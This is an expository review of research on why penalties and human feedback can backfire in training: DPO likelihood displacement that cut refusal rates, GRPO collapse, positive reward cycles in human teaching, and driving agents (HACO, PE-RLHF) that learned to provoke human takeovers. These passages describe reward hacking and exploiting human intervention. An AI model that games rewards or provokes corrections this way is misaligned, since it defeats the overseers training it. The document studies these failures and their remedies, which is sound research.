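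Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term **likelihood displacement** for cases where the preferred answer becomes less likely even though the training objective improves. They trained three small open models on one prompt at a time. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

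Their second experiment was closer to real safety training. They had each model answer a set of unsafe requests twice, ranked refusals above compliant answers, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they trained the model against one refusal and towards a slightly better one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

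The penalty lowered the probability of refusals in general instead of strengthening the particular refusals it targeted, and this made compliance, which the training was meant to discourage, more likely. Razin and colleagues then measured how similar the model's hidden vectors were for the two answers in each pair. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar vectors raised the refusal rate. They also note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, where displacement may be harmless.

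Deng and colleagues looked for the same effect in GRPO. They gave small models mathematics problems and kept those where eight attempts produced both right and wrong answers. They then made one update and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. It barely rose for some problems and fell for others. When they removed the penalties and kept only the positive updates, the probability usually rose much more.

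The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly, but left out 29 when comparing the two lists and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token of that attempt equally, including the correct steps that also appeared in successful attempts.

Even so, removing all the penalties lowered one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 41.14 to 39.84. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it did most to make right answers less likely gave 41.94. These differences are small. One of the five tests has 30 questions, so a single question on it moves the average by about 0.7 points.

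The effect was much larger in agents that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models to look up facts before answering. Training with plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four. In one model, about 60% of the wrong attempts by step 140 began with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt. Training penalised these good searches because the attempts later went wrong. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the right answers for more than half of the sampled questions. That probability had been falling since about step 60, but the decline was easy to miss because the reward was still rising.

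A rule that resists drops in the probability of successful attempts prevented the collapse and raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.350 to 0.480. The comparison gave plain GRPO an advantage by using its best version saved before the collapse.

### Flawed actions that survive negative feedback

Shared features can also stop a penalty from reducing the mistake it targets. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined why agents trained with GRPO keep making pointless moves, such as repeating an action that has just achieved nothing. They argue that a common explanation, that these moves sometimes occur in successful attempts and share the credit, is incomplete because failed attempts should more than cancel out that credit.

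Suppose an agent takes a flawed action with probability $q$, and the action lowers its chance of success by $r$. The average success rate already includes a loss of $qr$, so attempts with the flaw fall short of the average by $r - qr$. Weighting this by how often the flaw occurs gives its expected advantage, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[A] = -q\,(r - qr) = qr(q-1)$$

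This value is negative whenever the action does harm and the agent doesn't take it every time. The calculation assumes that the flaw occurs equally often in attempts that would otherwise have succeeded or failed, but Liu and colleagues found repeated actions more often in failed attempts, which should make the feedback even more negative. Yet the share of repetitions that the agent made consistently, in five of ten trials, rose during training.

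Liu and colleagues attribute this to **gradient coupling**, in which an update for one situation also changes the probabilities of actions in similar situations. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, each prompt is nearly the same as the one before, and the agent chooses from a small set of commands. An update that makes "open the drawer" more likely where it helps can also make it more likely where the drawer is already open. To test this, they trained on a single example for one step, and the probabilities of actions in other examples shifted too.

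To see how coupling can beat a penalty, treat the push from similar good actions as a constant $c$. The net push on the flawed action is

$$c - rq(1-q)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.03$, this is −0.02 when the agent makes the mistake half the time and +0.012 when it makes it 90% of the time. The two effects cancel out at about 18% and 82%. A mistake that starts below 82% settles at around 18%, while one that starts above 82% becomes more frequent until it is nearly certain. Liu and colleagues call everything above 50% the "danger zone" because the penalty weakens from there on. In practice, $c$ should shrink as the good actions approach certainty, so some mistakes may become more frequent before they decline.

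To remedy this, they also trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that its hidden vectors for the two would move apart. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 80.8 to 86.5 on ALFWorld and from 49.0 to 54.5 on a similar game about science experiments. Reduced coupling is a plausible explanation for the gain, but the classifier also learned from a larger model's judgements and training took about a third longer, which could explain it too. Reducing the penalty on shared tokens, which had helped slightly in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, lowered two models' scores on one set of ALFWorld tasks, from 85.9 to 82.7 and from 91.7 to 89.4, because the shared tokens there contained much of the reasoning that the agent needed to get right.

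### Training on wrong answers alone

If penalties usually backfired, a model trained only with penalties should get worse. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. By "negative reinforcement" they mean penalising wrong answers, which psychologists would call punishment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems, scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One version learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved at least once in 1, 16 or 256 tries.

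| Training | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of GRPO's improvement on the first try. They also preserved the variety of the model's answers, whereas rewarding right answers alone made the model repeat the same few solutions and solve fewer problems when given many tries. In a second model, Qwen3-4B, penalties alone scored 94.0% on the first try, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

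Zhu and colleagues explain the result by following where the probability goes. When training penalises a token $y$, the pushes on the logits are proportional to

$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \;\text{ for the penalised token,} \qquad +\pi_v\,\pi_y \;\text{ for any other token } v$$

Suppose the right answer is 7, and the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.4 and 2 a probability of 0.1. Penalising 6 pushes it down by 0.25, and pushes 7 up by 0.20 and 2 up by 0.05. The right answer gains most because it already had a higher probability than 2. The penalties stop once the model no longer answers 6.

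The penalty is also weak when $\pi_y$ is close to 1. This protects ordinary grammar, which also appears in wrong answers, but it makes a mistake hard to remove when the model assigns it a probability near 1, as in the danger zone.

### What separates the two results

These studies differ in model, task and algorithm, so explaining why penalties helped in some and did harm in others is partly guesswork. The most important condition is probably whether the model already has a good alternative. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' model could solve 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, and it solved the same share afterwards. The penalties made it better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

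If the right answer in the example instead has a probability of only 0.01, and two wrong answers have 0.60 and 0.39, penalising the first wrong answer pushes the second up by 0.234 and the right one by 0.006. The penalty mostly replaces one mistake with another. *R³L* (2026) analyses training in which failures dominate like this, and concludes that penalties scatter probability until the model loses its structured behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, write that penalising a failed call to a software tool discourages that call but doesn't teach the model what to do instead, and that small models often follow one invalid call with another.

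The effect of a penalty also depends on how precisely it separates bad steps from good ones. A penalty on a whole attempt also penalises its correct steps, though rewards for successful attempts normally offset some of this effect. *TTPO* (2026) describes a method that applies GRPO only to failed attempts, so it has no such rewards and instead restricts the penalty to the tokens most likely to have caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues did not need this restriction, but they were training on single answers to mathematics problems. In a long agent task, good and bad attempts may share most of their steps.

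Sampling new answers during training probably also helps. Zhu and colleagues did this and checked each answer against a known solution, so the penalty stopped once the model stopped making the mistake. Razin and colleagues used fixed preference pairs, so training could keep widening the gap between two refusals even after the model had changed.

Penalising near-misses may make a model better at telling right answers from similar wrong ones while making it less likely to write the right ones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, one extra wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one extra right example, and that plausible wrong answers help most. Deng and colleagues found that nearly right answers did the most to hold back right ones. Both findings can be true because displacement can lower the probability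 of a right answer while widening its lead over a similar wrong one.

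## Do human teachers' praise and scolding add up to a reward for misbehaving?

In most of those experiments, a program graded the answers by a fixed rule. People who train an agent tend instead to respond to each step as it happens, praising progress, scolding a lapse and praising again when the agent corrects it. If an algorithm adds up these responses, the agent may earn more reward by lapsing and recovering than by behaving well throughout.

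In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether ordinary people give feedback like this. They asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs to walk to a house along a path, staying out of the garden. The yard had nine tiles:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

The correct route is up, up, right, right. After watching a dog make one move, participants set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1). The instructions said that points equally far from the middle were equally good or bad. Each participant rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog.

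Ho and colleagues then added up the ratings around a six-step loop. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, turns down into the garden, takes another step down through it, and steps left to where it began. A teacher who praises every right move and scolds every wrong one gives

$$0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +1.0$$

The dog has trampled the garden and never reached the house, but it has gained more reward than it lost and can repeat the loop. The participants' actual ratings for the loop averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A loop like this, which returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward, is called a **positive reward cycle**.

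The praise reinforces the detour, not the scolding, since the loop would earn +2.0 without the scolding. The teacher rewards the dog for the same three correct steps on every lap and also for leaving the garden. Withholding praise for leaving isn't enough to fix this, because the loop would still earn +0.5.

In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and added new experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They reported that 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. So most participants would have agreed that the loop benefited the dog, at least if someone had pointed it out.

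A learner that discounts later rewards might prefer to go home even if the loop's total is positive, so Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy for each participant's ratings. With a discount factor of 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of ratings led the learner back to a tile it had already visited.

The participants fell into two main groups. Fifteen praised right moves and scolded wrong ones, much as in the sum above. Another sixteen praised any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Most of the second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. The wording of the scale made no detectable difference either. In a repeat with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits created at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who used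 only scolding and praise.

### Does the praise fade as the dog improves?

Rating isolated moves by 24 different dogs is an odd way to teach. In their second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people each train one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve until it behaved perfectly on days six and seven, then walk the six-step loop on day eight. Feedback for the loop still added up to +0.67 on average, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

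The 2019 paper extended this to thirteen days with 41 new participants. After seven perfect days, the loop earned +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People had reduced their praise for correct steps along the path, but it still averaged about +0.43 a step.

So the loop may eventually stop producing reward. But these dogs improved whatever the teacher did, and a learner that exploited the praise might never behave perfectly for seven days in a row.

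### Feedback as reward and feedback as message

Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. The first treats feedback $f$ as reward and estimates how much each move will eventually bring in:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

The learner then picks the move with the highest $Q$. Suppose a day lasts at most ten steps, the teacher gives +1 for entering the house, and there is no discounting. Going straight home earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. One lap of the loop followed by the correct route takes exactly ten steps and earns 3.5. With no limit on steps, the learner can earn more by looping forever than by going home, however large the finite reward for going home is.

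The second kind of learner treats feedback as a message about what the teacher wants. It starts with a probability for every policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher might have in mind, and updates these by Bayes' rule after each response:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of moves and feedback so far. In each state, the learner picks the move that is most likely to be the one the teacher wants:

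$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi^*} P(a \mid \pi^*, s)\, P(\pi^* \mid h_t)$$

In the live experiments, the learner assumed that the likelihood of feedback $f$ was $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ after a right move and $1/(1+e^{2f})$ after a wrong one. Praise of +0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that the move was right by about 2.7, and a scolding of -0.5 divides them by the same amount.

On the path tile next to the house, for example, the dog can go right to the house, left along the path, or down into the garden. If all three moves start out equally likely to be correct, one scolding for going down cuts the probability of "down" from 33% to 16%. One praise for going right then raises "right" to 67%. More laps only give the second learner more evidence against going down. Feedback that rewards the first learner for looping can therefore teach the second learner the whole route.

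The difference disappears when the learner takes only one action, because there is no later feedback to collect. RLHF usually treats a complete answer as one action, which rules out this kind of loop, but the loop can arise when an agent takes many steps and people score each one.

### When the learner responds

In the last three experiments, 540 people taught live algorithms for ten game days of up to ten steps each. In the first, the dog made a random move a fifth of the time. In the second, it always followed what it had learned. The third repeated the first but replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone.

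Each experiment used six algorithms, four of which treated feedback as reward. Two of these learned the value of moves by trial and error, and two planned ahead with a map of the yard. Each pair had a neutral version and an optimistic one, which rated untried moves as good. The other two algorithms treated feedback as a message, but started with different assumptions about what the teacher might want.

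| Learner | Stayed on the path | Learned the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Message, with every policy equally likely at first | Yes | Yes, and fastest |
| Message, assuming each tile is good, bad or neutral | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |
| Reward, by trial and error | Mostly | Usually not |
| Reward, by planning | Mostly | Usually not, and less often than by trial and error |

The planners did worse at the task because they were better at finding the loops. In the two dog experiments, the optimistic learners also did worse than the neutral ones, because they explored more and found behaviour that earned more reward. A learner that was poor at maximising reward sometimes kept going home out of habit.

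The reward learners could be taught. Before the first live experiment, Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house along the path and punished only backtracking or entering the garden. These teachers succeeded with all six algorithms, but the human participants rarely found this approach.

Teachers also didn't adapt much when their approach failed. If they had noticed that a learner was collecting praise instead of going home, they could have praised it less for the steps along the way. They didn't do this more for reward learners than for message learners in any of the three experiments. In the first, they praised the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. In the second, they gave reward learners relatively more praise for steps near the house, which made the loops more attractive.

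Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean their feedback as communication. They have strong evidence that the feedback works badly as a reward, but weaker evidence about what people intend, because someone who meant to offer incentives but didn't foresee the loop would give much the same feedback. The researchers also designed the yard so that sensible signalling would create a loop, and gave the learners no other motives, such as tiredness or wanting to go indoors. They leave open whether parents create loops that real children exploit.

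### People praise more than they scold

Earlier studies had found that people don't give rewards the way standard algorithms assume. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. They may also have given up on negative feedback because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

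Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded Sophie for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. They were apparently trying to tell her what to pick up next, but the algorithm credited the reward to what she had just done. These teachers did adapt in some ways, giving more feedback once they saw that it helped, and many stopped rewarding particular objects when this seemed to have no special effect.

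In 2012, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, connected this generosity to endless loops, which they called "positive circuits". In their own earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, including eight whose agents could barely play Tetris. Even with discounting, a loop can be worth a lot. One that pays an average of 0.5 a step at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth

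$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

so a single reward at the goal would have to be about that large to compete.

Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents to maximise the reward predicted by models of 19 people's feedback, using different discount factors. With no discounting, the agents performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, but they collected more predicted reward per attempt than agents trained to maximise only immediate reward. The 19 people had originally taught an agent of the latter kind, though, so their feedback may have suited it better.

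A second experiment removed this problem by having 42 people train agents that already used one of five discount factors. The agents again did worse as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop of actions with a positive total reward.

In this study, the trainers' feedback did become more negative when the agent gave more weight to future reward. One participant wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later finding that teachers failed to adapt. An agent that wanders more will receive more punishment even if its trainer judges each move as before, whereas Ho and colleagues compared the praise people gave for the same correct steps.

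Setting the discount factor to zero prevents the loops, because the agent then considers only the feedback it expects for its next move. But such an agent learns what to do at each point without learning what the teacher is trying to achieve, so if something blocks the usual route, it can't use the teacher's goal to find another.

Knox and Stone, in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, later tried a different remedy, in which reaching the goal no longer ends the task. In the garden example, this would mean putting the dog back at the start each time it got home. The correct route would then earn 2.5 points every four steps, or 0.625 a step, compared with about 0.17 for the six-step loop. They found that this reduced the problem and let agents that plan ahead learn successfully from human feedback. The problem returned when the algorithm updated states near the agent more often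 than distant ones, which Knox and Stone expected to be necessary for learning on larger problems.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

Praise may have faded in the dog experiments because people were judging whether a move was better than what the learner usually did. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with another virtual dog. Everyone rated the same first step of a safe but roundabout route, on a scale from −50 to 50, but the dog's earlier behavior varied.

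| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the forbidden area) | +9.8 |
| Alright (took the roundabout route) | −18.3 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 |

People rewarded a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it wasn't. A fixed reward function can't represent this because it always assigns the same number to the same step, but the advantage can because its baseline changes with the policy. An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the action becomes habitual, and a mediocre action has a positive advantage for a bad learner and a negative one for a good learner.

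MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An ordinary policy-gradient method calculates the advantage from rewards. COACH uses the person's feedback in its place:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the garden, a scolding pushes down the probability of entering and praise pushes up the probability of leaving. COACH does not add up future feedback, so the praise for leaving cannot make entering look worthwhile. It also subtracts no average from the feedback, so a mild scolding can't turn into a positive advantage as it can under GRPO.

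This protection depends on applying feedback to the right step. COACH lets each response affect earlier moves, multiplying its weight by $\lambda$ for each step back. On one lap of the garden loop, the weighted feedback for the first step into the garden totals −0.52 if $\lambda = 0.5$, but +0.70 if $\lambda = 0.95$, because much of the later praise then counts toward that step. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.95, but for a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so most of the weight fell within the previous second.

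One of the researchers used COACH to teach this robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. An older algorithm, TAMER, which learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simpler ones. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and later gave just one. That single reward lowered the feedback TAMER predicted for staying, and the robot drove off. Praise had made the behaviour less likely, which is the opposite problem from a reprimand making a behaviour more likely.

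The comparison is informal, since the trainer knew how COACH worked and the paper gives no success rates over repeated trials. The guarantee that COACH converges also assumes that feedback matches the advantage, at least on average, and people's feedback doesn't quite do so. After seven perfect days, Ho's participants still praised steps whose advantage should have been close to zero. Later designs that treat feedback as information must make similar assumptions about what people mean by it.

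### Charging for lost progress

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to give step-by-step rewards to a learner that does add them up. They were responding partly to failures like one recounted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Two researchers had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a football-playing robot, whose rewards for getting the ball can outweigh its reward for scoring.

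The remedy is to give every state a number, its **potential** $\Phi(s)$, and to reward each step by the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the garden, let the potential of each path tile be minus its distance from the house, so the start is −4 and the last path tile is −1. Give every garden tile −5 and the house 0. Without discounting, the six-step loop then adds up as follows:

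| Move | Teacher who praises right moves and scolds wrong ones | Change in potential | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +0.5 | −4 to −3 | +1 |
| Up | +0.5 | −3 to −2 | +1 |
| Right | +0.5 | −2 to −1 | +1 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −1 to −5 | −4 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 | −5 to −5 | 0 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | −5 to −4 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+1.0** | | **0** |

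The total is zero whatever potentials the designer chooses, because the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) = 0 \quad \text{when } s_n = s_0$$

With discounting, the shaping rewards from a single lap may not add up to exactly zero. But over $n$ steps they add up to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term is zero if the dog reaches the house and shrinks towards zero if it walks forever. Every complete route from the start therefore gets the same bonus of +4, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this in every environment.

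Under this guarantee, a dog that cuts through the garden and then goes home also gets +4, because it earns back everything it lost on entering. Potential-based scolding can guide the dog while it learns, but it adds no lasting penalty for trampling flowers. An owner who wants a lasting penalty has to put it in the main reward, along with the reward for getting home.

The method doesn't always speed up learning much, either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found only marginal gains in speed over ordinary shaping, though its results depended much less on the size of the rewards.

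Untrained people are unlikely to give feedback in this form. They would need to assign every position a consistent value and respond only to the difference. They would have to deduct four points when the dog enters the garden from the last path tile but only one when it enters from the start, although both moves break the same rule. People who are signalling right and wrong have no reason to make that distinction. The sixteen participants who praised any step onto the path rewarded some moves that should have lost the dog a point. People who praise less as a learner improves also change the value of a step, which should stay fixed. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the mistake, as Ho and colleagues note that positive cycles are common even when people who understand reinforcement learning design the rewards.

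## Will an agent make mistakes so that a human takes over?

Unlike the teachers in the garden, who could only react to a mistake, a safety driver can also undo one by taking the wheel and steering the car back into its lane. This is a **takeover**, in which a human replaces the agent's action with their own. A program that only blocks an action leaves the agent where it was, able to try again, but a takeover usually moves it to a better position. If the agent gets credit for that improvement, training can reinforce the mistake that led to the takeover.

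Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, reported something close to this. They trained a simulated car with Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). A person sat at a steering wheel and watched the car drive among traffic, cones and warning triangles. When the car was about to do something dangerous, the person pressed a paddle and took control. The car received no reward for progress and no penalty for crashing, so it learned only from the takeovers and from the driving that the person allowed.

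HACO's car trained for about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The human drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps, and the car crashed about 30 times. The researchers then tested it without a human in 50 new scenes. It reached its destination 83% of the time, about as often as the best conventional method they tried, which had used a million steps and crashed some 2,770 times in training.

### How a rescue raises the value of a mistake

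HACO learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation. Whenever the human takes over, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action it replaced. It also passes value backwards from each step to the one before. Leaving out a bonus for exploration, the update is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Suppose the car drifts to the edge of the road and the human steers it back. The human's steering gets a value of, say, 1, and the action it replaced gets a low value. But the human did not replace the agent's earlier actions, which brought the car to the edge. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action just before the takeover gets 0.9 and the one before that gets 0.81. If staying in the lane would have put off the next takeover for ten steps, staying gets only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so drifting has a higher value than driving properly.

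Li and colleagues explain that this value belongs to the agent and the human driving together. For the pair, heading for the edge is safe because the human steers back. For the agent alone, it ends off the road. (Their formula samples the next action from the agent's own policy, so it doesn't give exactly the joint value. But training moves that policy towards the human's actions, so their high values can still spread backwards.)

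HACO normally penalizes the agent for takeovers. When the researchers removed this penalty, the agent drove straight at the road boundary. Its test success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.00. Its return, a score for progress and speed that the researchers used only in testing, fell from 349 to 85.

### Charging for takeovers

The cost depends on how much the agent's action differs from the human's:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{agent}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{agent}} \rVert\, \lVert a_{\text{human}} \rVert}$$

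The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost runs from 0, when they point the same way, to 2, when they are opposite. An action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the agent chooses (0.5, 0.5) and the human chooses (−0.5, 0.5), they accelerate equally but steer in opposite directions, and the cost is 1. The formula ignores the size of an action, so if both only brake, the cost is 0 even when the agent brakes gently and the human brakes hard.

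HACO penalises the agent only at the first step of a takeover, because the action at that step prompted the human to step in. It learns a second value, $Q^{\text{int}}$, which estimates future takeover penalties, and trains the agent to maximise $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$. The penalty therefore also carries back to earlier actions. In the example, a penalty of 1 at the takeover would lower the value of drifting by 0.81 and cancel its gain. A larger penalty would make staying in the lane the better choice.

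Li and colleagues also tried a flat cost of 1 whenever the human took over. The agent learned not to move from its starting point, and its success rate was again 0.00. They attribute this to human reaction time. Suppose the agent drifts right, then starts steering left just before the human takes over and does the same. A flat cost penalises the agent despite its correction, whereas the cosine cost is close to zero because the two actions agree. If good and bad driving both bring penalties, the agent can minimise them by staying parked. Similarly, a language model that is penalised heavily for errors can minimise its penalties by declining every question.

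This explanation is plausible, but the researchers tested only one flat penalty and didn't vary the delay. A penalty of 1 may have been too large compared with the values the agent had learned.

There is now better evidence that a penalty for each takeover often falls on the wrong action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised simulated ones and took over when a robot was failing or making too little progress. The researchers compared the human and robot actions using values from fully trained reference policies. The human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A flat penalty would also have applied in the remaining cases, where the robot's action was at least as good.

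### Attempts to repeat the result

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, built a similar system in the same driving simulator and added a penalty for disrupting the traffic behind the car. As in the earlier system, the agent drove at the boundary when there was no penalty for takeovers and stayed still when there was a flat one. The same group's later system, PE-RLHF (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*), can overrule the human during a takeover. It chooses between the human's action and one from a traffic model, using the one it estimates to be better. The table shows the share of test drives that reached the destination.

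| Version | HACO | HAIM-DRL | PE-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No cost on takeovers | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Without the cosine cost | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Human takes over less often | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.58 |

HAIM-DRL adds less support than it seems to, because its results are almost the same as HACO's throughout. One success rate matches to three decimal places, which is surprising for separate experiments with human drivers. PE-RLHF's results are clearly different from HACO's. Removing the takeover cost also made PE-RLHF's agent perform much worse, but it still completed about a third of its drives.

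In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler case. They first tried giving a reward of +1 for every step that the human drove. They also wanted to give −1 for the agent's rejected action, but the standard update needs to know what happened after an action, and the car had carried out the human's action instead. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the human kept control. This is expected, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, permanent human control is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while driving well alone is worth nothing.

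They describe this as a preliminary experiment and give no figures. Still, it is probably the clearest example of an agent learning to cause corrections, because the agent was rewarded for the takeover itself.

To fix this, the researchers set the values directly, training $Q$ towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action it replaced. Values then pass backward to other steps, as in HACO. The method has no separate penalty for takeovers, yet the agent completed 86% of its test drives. Without the backward passing, it completed only 22%.

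This result is a problem for the simple explanation of HACO's failure, because if passing value back from takeovers were enough to make an agent seek them, this agent should have sought them too. One difference is that this agent's target values are fixed at +1 and −1, whereas HACO's original objective keeps pushing the two values apart. In a second driving simulator, replacing the fixed targets with an objective like HACO's reduced success from 73% to 27%. But changing how the method sampled its data, or making the agent's actions random, reduced success by about as much, so the fixed targets can't be the whole explanation.

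### Was the agent doing it deliberately?

Li and colleagues write that an agent may learn to "deliberately abuse human intervention", but their experiment doesn't show that the agent did anything deliberately. The agent observed the car's own state, its route and the distances to nearby objects, but not the human, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was ready to take over. It drove at the boundary even in tests where nobody was. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned value would do the same without knowing what a human is or why the car keeps returning to the road.

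A weaker claim, that the agent came to cause takeovers because they raised its value, is likely true, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Li and colleagues report that the agent made the human take over all the time, but their ablation results contain only test scores. The takeover rate during training would be more direct evidence, especially if it rose as the agent learned.

The takeover cost both discourages takeovers and gives the agent information about how its action differed from the human's. Without that information, the agent may have failed partly because it learned less about how to drive. A cleaner experiment would still leave the cost out but stop value from passing back across the start of a takeover. If the agent then stayed on the road, the value of the rescue caused the original failure.

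One person supervised each HACO experiment, and the researchers ran the versions without the normal cost only once. The full system's success rate varied by about 0.04 across three runs, so a fall from 0.83 to 0.00 is unlikely to be ordinary variation. But the supervisor and the equipment can make a large difference. In the PE-RLHF study, HACO's success rate was 0.82 with supervisors who had at least 20 hours' experience in the simulator and 0.75 with supervisors who had less than an hour. The inexperienced supervisors drove for 48% of the training steps, and the experienced ones for 31%. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, it completed only 14% of its test drives, even with the takeover cost.

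All of these cars were simulated. A supervisor in a real car would probably take over sooner, so fewer takeovers would happen at the very edge of the road. Earlier takeovers could reduce the problem, or they could become so common that more of the agent's values depend on them.

### Robots that finish with human help

Robots that learn physical tasks provide a different test, because they usually get a reward for finishing even if a human helped. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns from both its own attempts and human takeovers. It reached 100% success on nearly all its tasks within one to two and a half hours of training. The total time humans spent intervening fell sharply, so the robots evidently didn't learn to depend on human help.

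Discounting gives one possible reason. Suppose finishing earns 1, $\gamma$ is 0.98, and a robot can finish alone in 50 steps or make a mistake and finish with help in 80. The two returns are

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.98^{80} \approx 0.20$$

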